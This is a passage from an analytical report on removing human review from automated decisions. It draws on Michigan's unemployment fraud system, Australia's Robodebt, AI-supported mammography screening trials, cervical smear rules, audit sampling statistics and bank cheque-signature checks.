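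Suppose a false finding earns an agency $1,000 if the person doesn't challenge it and costs $3,000 if they do. The agency then gains from false findings unless more than a quarter of people challenge them. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. At that rate, the agency in the example would gain $720 on average from each false finding, so on purely financial grounds it would never pay for review, however high the error rate. This matters even if officials didn't want false findings, because they couldn't see the problem in their budget.

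There were other warnings. The backlog of unemployment appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and republished by Government Technology show that officials should have known about a major data-import fault more than a year before they stopped the automated decisions.

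The agency switched those decisions off in August 2015, after 22 months. The court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says that its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, acted because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor was also reviewing the agency around then. In September the department warned her that an automated system may not decide fraud cases, and she replied that her staff had found no such rule. What staff told her about the system therefore seems to have been the immediate cause, though federal pressure may have contributed.

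After the switch, trained staff decided every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a legal settlement that made the new practice binding. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

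Repairing the harm took much longer than restoring review. In August 2017 the state was still refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action that began in 2015 led to a further $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced seven years later. A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

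The scandal brought back human decisions on fraud accusations at the agency, but it didn't protect the checks on payments. In April 2020, as pandemic claims surged, the agency's leaders set out a tradeoff between paying quickly and avoiding overpayment. Auditors later estimated that it had overpaid $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021).

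### Australia's Robodebt

Australia removed human work from an earlier stage, the collection of evidence. Since 1991 its welfare agency had compared people's reported income with tax records. If the two didn't match, a compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could estimate fortnightly income from an annual total only after trying everything else.

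An automated system replaced most of this in July 2016. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues write in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that people now had to find and enter their own pay records, going back as far as six years. If they didn't, the system averaged their income from the tax data and calculated a debt. The Australian press called the system Robodebt.

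Averaging fails when income is uneven, because benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight. Suppose a person earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the system spreads the $13,000 evenly over the year, they seem to have earned $500 a fortnight while on benefits and hidden $6,500. They may then appear to owe a debt even though they reported everything correctly.

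The old process had handled about 20,000 cases a year. The new one sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the agency expected to make 783,000 assessments in its first financial year, about 39 times the old number. If the officers had kept working at their old pace, they could have fully investigated about 2.6% of these. Even that would have been very useful, because a random sample of 400 full investigations could estimate an error rate of 20% to within about four percentage points.

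The expansion would probably have raised the error rate even if the method had stayed the same. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers used to review the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. When the agency went from 20,000 such files to hundreds of thousands, it included many weaker cases, and at the same time it stopped gathering the evidence that would have cleared them.

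*Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) cites reports of a 20% error rate, or about 4,000 notices a week. This figure understated the problem, because the averaging method itself was unlawful. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of repayments on all debts that relied even partly on averaging. The 2022 report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

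### Three years of warnings

Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by December 2016. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies, published a report that criticised the system's fairness, transparency and ease of use, and recommended improvements. But Meers and colleagues, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the debts were accurate given the information the agency had when it made each decision. The arithmetic was correct, but the agency couldn't tell from annual income what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

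The agency accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying them out. Clearer letters and a better website would have helped some people avoid a false debt, but the system still averaged the income of those who didn't respond. Fixing the visible problems may even have made the scheme easier to defend.

The government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income in November 2019, 40 months after the online system began, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful late that year, and that ministers had ignored warnings for almost five years. The statement comes from a government whose political opponents ran the scheme,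 but the long delay is not in doubt.

As in Michigan, compensation took even longer. An initial class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026, almost ten years after the system started.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the Australian government consider a common legal framework for automation, with a clear way to challenge decisions and published rules that experts could examine. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated systems. It didn't recommend that a person check every automated decision. These proposals fit the replacement view, since people would check the system rather than each decision.

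### What brought review back

Visible errors were not enough to bring human review back in either benefit system. Michigan's officials had signs of trouble for more than a year, and Australia's for three. The errors fell on people with little money or influence, while the savings and penalties went to the government. At YouTube, wrongful removals upset the people who supply its videos, so the company bore more of the harm.

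Appeals helped individuals but were a poor way to detect wider problems. People appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals and about 7% of Michigan's fraud findings. Even successful appeals don't lead to wider changes if an agency treats each as a separate case. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal decisions that raised significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention, which suggests that this hadn't been happening reliably.

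Courts and laws did more, but in different ways. In Australia, the ruling made it impossible to keep defending the method as a cheap approximation. In Michigan, the agency had already switched off automatic fraud findings before the main rulings, and the law's contribution was to stop it from switching them on again. (The section on affordable partial review returns to legal minimums.)

There is no sign that advertisers brought review back in any of these cases. Advertisers want to keep their ads away from harmful posts, but they care much less about whether a platform removes harmless ones. Their pressure could therefore push a platform to remove more posts automatically, as YouTube did in 2020, instead of paying people to check them.

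These cases can't show how often review returns after a cut, because courts and inquiries examine the cuts that went badly. An agency that replaced its reviewers with accurate software would attract little attention. The cases do suggest that Meta's cuts will be harder to reverse than YouTube's. YouTube's reviewers were waiting to come back, whereas Meta is reducing its use of the companies that supply reviewers and would have to pay to rebuild that capacity. If Meta's new systems make serious mistakes, human review seems most likely to return for the kinds of posts where a regulator or court demands it.

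## Can a second human reader be dropped safely? Double reading in radiology

In Michigan and Australia, officials removed human checks and only afterwards found out what those checks had been catching. In breast screening, researchers have mostly studied the effects first, following more than half a million women to see what happens when AI takes over part of the reading. In the main European studies, a person still looks at every scan.

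Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently read the same mammogram (a breast X-ray) and settle any disagreement. Radiologists are scarce and nearly all scans are normal, so the second reading is an obvious thing to cut. On the threshold view, programmes should drop it once the extra cancers it finds no longer justify its cost.

### What the second reader adds

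A systematic review by Dinnes and colleagues (2001) found that double reading detects 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for every 900 to 3,300 second readings.

German screening found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If two readers each missed 30% of cancers purely by chance, only 9% would get past both. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the scan or hadn't yet developed, so more readers would not have found them either.

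A second reader can also create false alarms. If either reader alone could recall a woman for more tests, the mistakes of both would add up. Programmes therefore hold a further discussion before recalling anyone. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Norway usually settles the decision by consensus or arbitration when both readers flag a scan or when they disagree. Germany's rules require both readers to confer with a head radiologist if either finds a scan suspicious.

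*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this process at 12 German sites. Of every 1,000 women, 118 had a scan that went to a conference, 42 had to return for tests and six had cancer. The conferences cleared nearly two thirds of the 118.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) conditionally recommend double reading over single reading, with moderate certainty about the evidence.

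In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. European countries tend to screen less often and recall fewer women, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. More frequent screening makes a second reader less valuable, because the next scan can find a missed cancer sooner.

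American clinics adopted an earlier kind of software, computer-aided detection, as a second reader for mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without it and found no benefit. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Replacing a second reader with a machine is therefore not safe by default, and newer systems needed testing.

### Sending low-risk scans to one reader

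A shortage of radiologists makes each second reading harder to justify, because it takes time away from patients who need a diagnosis. The shortage and the workload make double reading hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Even so, programmes made no large cuts to second reading until AI could sort scans by risk, and then they cut it only for scans the AI rated as lower risk.

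The table compares the three main European studies. PRAIM is the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, and its rates are statistically adjusted, as explained below.

| | MASAI, Sweden | Capital Region, Denmark | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 118,997 | 461,818 |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Before and after AI | Radiologists chose whether to use AI |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | One for most, two for the riskiest | One for most, two for the rest | Two |
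| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 without AI, 6.4 with | 7.0 before, 8.2 after | 5.7 without, 6.7 with |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 19.4 without, 20.9 with | 30.9 before, 24.6 after | 38.3 without, 37.4 with |
| Cut in readings | 44% | 33.5% | None |

MASAI is the strongest test because it assigned women at random. In its AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If one scan in ten scores 10, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45% cut, close to the trial's actual reduction. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

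Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. However, finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones, since some tumours would never have caused harm.

A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. This result is consistent with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed.

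Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates this result with the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases", because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The firmer finding is that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group.

Even that figure depends on what the extra cancers were. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 might otherwise have appeared at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help settle this, since it should find fewer cancers if AI found the extra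 ones early.

MASAI also tested two changes at once, removing one reader and giving the remaining reader AI marks. It therefore supports replacing the second reader with AI for lower-risk scans, but provides little evidence about how a single radiologist would do without AI.

### Denmark's change in routine screening

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI into routine screening on November 18, 2021, after simulations on past scans and without waiting for results from MASAI. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, says that buying and installing the system took three months. Vejborg, who runs the programme, describes the main goal as reducing radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable.

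One senior radiologist read each scan that the AI rated as likely normal, and two read the others. In May 2022 the programme raised the cut-off for single reading from a score of 5 to 7. The programme thus dropped the second reader for whole classes of scans on two dates, first when single reading began and again when the cut-off rose. Meta similarly dropped code review for whole classes of changes when managers moved its risk threshold.

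In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues found that screening detected more cancers and led to fewer recalls after the change. Both comparisons are weakened by a longer typical gap between screenings, which had grown from 845 to 993 days and gave cancers about five more months to develop. But among women with gaps of about 2.3 to 2.7 years, the detection rate still rose from 0.64% to 0.96%, so the longer gap probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

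The recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, but Vejborg puts it at 2.5% in the previous screening round, so it may simply have returned to normal after an unusual year.

In a later analysis of 270,974 women by Lauritzen and others, interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of the total, and the reading workload fell by 36%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from another before-and-after comparison, and the fall in interval cancers is only just statistically significant.

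Programmes also need to recheck a cut-off when the software or the scans change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Installing an update may therefore unintentionally change which women get two readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 12 sites in England's health service tried Google's system on new scans without letting it affect care. The scans differed enough from older ones to require a new cut-off.

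### Reading with the AI's opinion in view

Once a single radiologist reads most scans, the programme depends on that person continuing to read them carefully. The decay view predicts that this care will fade. Cancer is rare, which by itself makes readers more likely to miss it, and the AI has already rated these scans low-risk.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

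Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in screening, because a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and the radiologists knew their answers wouldn't affect a patient.

PRAIM provides some evidence from real work. Its AI, made by Vara, tagged about 57% of scans as normal. Radiologists who used the AI-supported viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, see this as a better use of time. They also acknowledge that the tags may exploit automation bias by discouraging radiologists from recalling women unnecessarily.

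The tags may have had a cost. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI considered normal. In the other group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer to submit a report, they found 25 among 107,164. The detection rate in the AI group was only a little over half as high:

| Scans the AI considered normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |
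| Women recalled per 100,000 | 1,230 | 1,084 |

This is consistent with a loss of attention, but radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, which suggests otherwise. The number of cancers is small, and the two groups of scans weren't strictly comparable, because radiologists chose the viewer for each scan and some used the AI viewer mainly for scans already tagged as normal. These choices also affect the study's main result. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 6.0, so most of the reported gain comes from correcting for the radiologists' choices. The correction seems reasonable, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary.

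PRAIM handled suspicious scans more cautiously. If the AI was confident that a scan was suspicious, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had called the scan normal, so the alert couldn't influence the first reading. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. They rejected about half of the alerts, so they weren't simply obeying the software. We will learn how many of those rejections were mistakes only as interval cancers appear.

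A newer approach is to show radiologists how reliable each AI reading is likely to be. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that one such system, presented at a conference in December 2026, had 93% sensitivity and that 94.6% of its negative results were correct. The second figure would be poor in ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so calling every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. The test scans must have included far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures how often radiologists would reject a wrong suggestion.

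### National decisions in 2026

Countries with access to the same trials have made different choices. Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* notes that Denmark's national health authority had recommended replacing the first of the two readers with AI if that proved efficient. New Italian guidance suggests that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*.

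Germany has been more reluctant, even though PRAIM took place there. In AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital, calls reading hundreds of normal mammograms "an inhuman task". But she says the national screening programme doesn't accept AI as a replacement for a radiologist's reading. A separate German programme, QuaMaDi, has allowed AI to do the second reading since July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

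The UK is first running its own trial, EDITH. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and should eventually include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (张, 2026). The health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, describes three groups. In the first, two people read each scan. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the scans, and one person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer while two read the others. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* explains that clinics are assigned to a group by the day and that women who decline AI get two human readers.

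The registration specifies in advance that each AI method should find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Enrolment runs until November 2028, and the final analysis needs about three more years of follow-up, so full results on interval cancers are unlikely before late 2031. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

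### Scans that no person reads

The next step would be to remove the last human reader and let AI clear the lowest-risk scans alone. Vejborg reports that in Denmark, with one radiologist per scan, radiologists read 53,438 low-risk scans and recalled 215 women, of whom 14 had cancer. That is one cancer for about 3,800 readings, or roughly 60 to 190 hours of reading per cancer at one to three minutes a scan.

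Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a woman gains from an earlier diagnosis, so the break-even point is open to dispute. The 14 cancers also helped the programme understand the AI's misses. All were new or had changed since the woman's previous scan, and the AI couldn't look at previous scans. This weakness alone may explain many of its misses, and the developer could try to fix it. Without a human reader, the programme would have learned of those cancers only when they caused symptoms or appeared at the next screening.

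In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI called normal. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women from these scans to find 20 cancers. On these figures, having radiologists read the scans that the AI calls normal finds a few more cancers but causes many false alarms.

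Older software made the trade-off look worse. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* simulated leaving low-scoring scans unread and found that cutting the workload by 47% would miss 7% of the cancers that radiologists could have found, while cutting it by 17% would miss 1%.

Removing human readers from every scan would be a much bigger change. In a Danish simulation that Vejborg describes, AI alone matched the radiologists' detection rate on 114,421 past scans, but false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. Vejborg estimates that one follow-up examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. The extra 3,718 false alarms would use up between half and four fifths of the reading time saved, and would frighten thousands of healthy women.

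Regulators have already allowed AI to read some medical images without a specialist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can issue reports without a radiologist for chest X-rays it classifies as normal. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system in 2018 that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist.

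Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested an autonomous system on 1,529 chest X-rays from Danish hospitals. It caught 99.1% of the abnormal ones but cleared only 7.8% of all the X-rays as normal. Hospital patients' X-rays often show something abnormal, so the system could save radiologists only a little work. It could save more in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

In a second study, Plesner and colleagues (2024) set another system to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did. The AI missed 27 critical findings and the reports missed 14. Two readers with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and a break-even calculation that treats all errors as equally harmful would not account for this. Both studies used existing images, so they can't show what happens to patients when no radiologist checks the AI's report. A Spanish breast-screening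 trial called AITIC was designed to test AI-only reading directly, by having AI alone clear low-risk scans while radiologists read the rest.

### Cervical smears as a precedent

Laboratories faced a similar choice decades ago. A technician looks through a microscope for abnormal cells in a cervical smear, and most smears are normal. Congress tightened the rules by law in 1988, after American newspapers exposed overworked laboratories that missed cancers. Federal regulations now limit a technician to 100 slides a day. Laboratories must also have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the slides that each technician calls negative, including some from higher-risk patients, before reporting those results.

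Re-examining a random tenth of the negative slides catches few of the missed cases. Suppose a laboratory examines 10,000 smears, of which 200 are abnormal, and technicians catch 80% of these. The other 40 are among the 9,840 slides marked negative. A random 984 of those slides would include about four missed cases, and a second technician with the same skill would catch about three. The laboratory would still miss about 37. The rule is more useful for identifying a careless technician, and it catches more missed cases when the slides are chosen from higher-risk patients.

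In 1998 the FDA went further and approved a machine called AutoPap for initial screening. The agency allowed the machine to set aside up to 25% of slides with no human review. People examined the rest, and the machine had to select at least 15% of all slides for a second look.

Full automation did not follow directly. A competing system approved in 2003, the ThinPrep Imager, selected 22 areas of each slide for a technician to view, so a person still looked at part of every slide. Many countries later made a test for the virus that causes most cervical cancer their first step, and laboratories there now examine smears mainly from women who test positive. This better test removed much of the human work, as expected under the replacement view.

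### Why one reader has stayed

Trials explain only part of the caution in breast screening. Denmark dropped the second reader for most scans based on simulations, almost two years before the first MASAI results came out. Germany's national programme kept both readers after PRAIM. National authorities decided whether to cut a reader, and the evidence made a cut easier to defend.

Screening programmes can also count errors that everyone missed, because cancer registries record interval cancers whether or not a person read the scan. Software teams and benefit agencies rarely have a comparable check. However, a fault in the AI could affect two or three years of screening before the numbers became clear.

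Liability gives radiologists a reason to stay involved. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI had caught the bleed, 73% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who makes the same mistake as the AI. That risk could make radiologists more careful, but it could also encourage them to defer to the AI. The experiment didn't test whom jurors would blame if no person had read the scan, which is probably the harder question for a hospital considering AI reports without human review.

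Professional rules seem to be the most direct reason cuts have stopped at one reader. In Denmark, at least one experienced radiologist assesses every examination and radiologists always make the final decision, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. EDITH has the same minimum. These rules aren't based on the break-even point. The Danish and German figures suggest that a single reading of the safest scans may already be close to that point. If a regulator lifted the minimum, human reading of those scans could end quite suddenly.

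## How auditors went from checking everything to checking a sample

Breast-screening programmes still have a person look at every scan, but financial auditors stopped examining every item about a century ago. An auditor is an independent accountant who gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain errors large enough to mislead investors. As companies grew, reading every entry became too expensive, so auditors began reading only a sample. This is the clearest case in which rising costs led to partial review rather than no review.

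### From every entry to test checks

*Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, dates the change to the start of the twentieth century. Many earlier audits had covered every transaction. American companies then grew so quickly that auditors began testing selected items instead.

For decades auditors had no agreed way of deciding how many items to test. A model audit programme from 1917 included selecting "a few book items" of inventory. Textbooks of the time suggested testing less at companies with good internal checks, but few auditors did this until the 1930s. In 1955 the accountants' institute published a study in which several accountants planned an audit of the same case. The study found "no clear-cut pattern" in how much they thought they should sample.

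Some auditors started using statistical methods in the 1950s, while others doubted that the methods belonged in auditing. In 1962 a committee of the institute concluded that professional standards permitted statistical sampling, and a general standard on sampling followed in 1981. Auditors had been sampling for about half a century before they adopted statistical methods, which gave them a way to choose a sample size and justify it.

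Auditors of companies listed in the US now follow PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates them. Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 530, in local editions such as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). (IAASA and the FRC, the Financial Reporting Council, are the Irish and UK audit regulators.)

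AS 2315 justifies sampling by comparing the cost and time of examining everything with the harm a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. If the comparison doesn't favour sampling, the auditor has to examine everything, but the PCAOB considers this seldom necessary.

Deming's all-or-none rule also compares costs, but the only benefit of inspection it includes is catching defects in the items inspected. An auditor samples to learn about the items nobody checks, and the first few hundred items sampled reveal far more about the unchecked ones than the next few thousand do.

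### Why 299 items can be enough

Suppose a share p of the items is faulty, and an auditor draws n items at random and recognises every fault. Each item has a 1 − p chance of being good, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

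When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample can calculate a 95% upper bound on the error rate. For a bound of 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean items, because the exact calculation, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, gives 298.07. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample of that size would be clean less than one time in 20.

The number of items in the population doesn't appear in the formula. (A very small population needs slightly fewer checks, about 294 for 10,000 items.) At $2 a check, as in the running example, the cost per item therefore falls as volume grows:

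| Items in the population | Cost of 299 checks | Sampling cost per item | Cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $598 | 6 cents | $20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $598 | 0.06 cents | $2 million |
| 10,000,000 | $598 | 0.006 cents | $20 million |

A stricter target costs more. Ruling out a 5% error rate takes 59 clean items, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

Good populations often fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 items will be free of errors only about 22% of the time. According to IAASA's edition of ISA 530, wrongly rejecting good accounts usually only creates extra work, while wrongly accepting bad ones makes an inappropriate opinion more likely. An auditor who expects an occasional error can allow for one by drawing a larger sample, 473 items for a 1% limit.

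Real samples are often much smaller than 299. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, published in 2023, compared the methods of seven large UK firms. When testing a company's internal controls, such as a manager's approval of each payment, two firms let teams use 25 items if they expected no failures and 40 if they allowed for one. At 90% confidence, 25 clean items rule out only failure rates above about 9%. That can be acceptable because a missing approval doesn't always mean the payment was wrong, and auditors have other evidence.

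The FRC also entered the same example into each firm's sample-size calculator. The population was worth £31.5 million, the auditors could tolerate £1.2 million of error, the risk was high, and there was no other evidence. The tolerable error was 3.8% of the total, so the 3/n rule gives a sample of 79 items. The firms' calculators gave between 71 and 79.

### What a clean sample can't rule out

Random sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. If ten million payments include ten catastrophic ones, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.03% chance of including any of them. To rule out a rate of one in a million, an auditor would have to check about three million items and find nothing wrong.

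Auditors partly avoid this problem by checking all the items that could do the most damage. In one of the AICPA's examples, a company has bought $2 million of equipment and other fixed assets, and five purchases account for $1.6 million. The auditor checks all five and then considers whether to sample the other 400. This works because the price of a purchase shows roughly how much harm an error could do. The length of an AI-written code change is a much poorer guide.

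When errors are clustered, an auditor who samples in whatever way is convenient can easily miss them. Suppose a company records the same number of entries on each of 250 days, and every entry on three of those days is wrong, so that 1.2% of all entries are wrong. An auditor who checked 299 entries picked at random from the whole year would miss all the errors only about 3% of the time. An auditor who picked five days at random and checked every entry from them would miss all the errors about 94% of the time, even if those days held thousands of entries. The FRC found several audits in which teams had recorded their selection as random but had picked items without a structured method.

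A clean sample also gives no information about errors that begin later, so a firm needs a new sample whenever its vendor updates the AI model.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If their detection rate is d, the upper bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

At a detection rate of 80%, ruling out a 1% error rate takes 373 clean items instead of 299. At 30%, roughly the rate among the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages, it takes 998. If review is only nominal and the detection rate is near zero, no sample is large enough, because the sample will look clean whatever the true error rate.

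The AICPA guide warns that no sampling method can measure this danger, but the guide and AS 2315 both suggest that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That seems optimistic, given how often experienced radiologists missed rare cancers. Planting known errors, which the next section covers, is a way to measure the danger.

Finally, a sample of recorded items can't reveal missing ones. To find bills a company has left out of its accounts, an auditor might sample later payments instead.

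### Banks and the signatures on cheques

Banks also faced rising volumes, but they wanted to stop forged cheques, not to estimate how common they were. An official comment to the original Uniform Commercial Code (a model law that US states adopt for business transactions), reproduced by the Hawaii State Legislature, put the average at large city banks at 300,000 items a day. BankersOnline's *Check Fraud Prevention Advice from ABA's Check Fraud Task Force* says that checking a signature normally takes no more than 15 or 20 seconds. At 15 seconds each, 300,000 cheques would take about 156 people eight hours to check.

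Many banks therefore stopped examining signatures on cheques below a set amount. The all-or-none rule predicts such a limit, because a missed forgery costs roughly the amount of the cheque. If examining a signature costs 10 cents, one cheque in 10,000 is forged, and examiners catch every forgery, the examination pays for itself only on cheques above $1,000.

The same limit appears in the First Circuit's *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988), a federal appeals ruling by Stephen Breyer. Until 1981 the bank had examined every cheque by hand. It then switched to examining all cheques above $1,000, suspicious ones between $100 and $1,000, and a random 1% of the others in that range. The change saved about $125,000 a year. A bank official testified that forgery losses had been $10,000 to $15,000 a year and, according to a feasibility study, would not change.

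In 1985 an employee of Zapata stole blank cheques from the company and forged a large number, mostly for $150 to $800. The bank paid out $109,247 before Zapata examined its statements closely and noticed. The bank had to cover the cheques it paid before late April. Zapata argued that the bank should cover the later ones too, because the bank hadn't taken ordinary care.

The court sided with the bank. It reasoned that whether a precaution is required depends on its cost relative to the risk of loss, and the break-even error rate rests on the same comparison. Zapata had offered no evidence that the new system let through more forgeries, let alone enough to outweigh the savings.

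The bank's figures may have understated the harm, because they covered only its own losses and not its customers'. Checking a random 1% of cheques seems to have helped little in this case. If the forged cheques averaged $500, there were about 220 of them, and the chance that the sample included at least one was roughly 90%. Either the sample happened to miss them all, or someone checked a forged signature and didn't notice anything wrong.

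Courts rejected some limits. The First Circuit contrasted the case with earlier ones that banks had lost, including one where the bank examined no cheques under $5,000 and another where it examined none at all. In a case before the Appellate Court of Illinois (1988), a bank admitted that it did not review even a sample of cheques under $1,000, which a sorting machine paid automatically.

A 1990 revision of the model law largely settled the matter in the banks' favour. According to NCLC's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* (2019), a bank that processes cheques automatically doesn't have to examine them, provided that its own procedures allow this and don't "vary unreasonably from general banking usage". A customer may still try to prove that the procedures are unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair, so automation is not a complete defence. In a Florida case, the Eleventh Circuit sent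 a dispute over forged cheques back to the lower court to decide whether the bank had taken ordinary care.

The revision also lets a court divide a loss between a careless customer and a careless bank, as the official comment in the D.C. Code explains. Customers now have 30 days instead of 14 to spot a repeat forger, because the volume of cheques has grown so much.

The revised law sets no minimum sample. Its test is also partly circular, because if most banks stop examining cheques under $5,000, not examining them becomes general banking usage. Much of the checking has moved to customers, as in the replacement view. Customers can check well because they know which cheques they wrote, but only if they read their statements.

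### Tools that test every transaction

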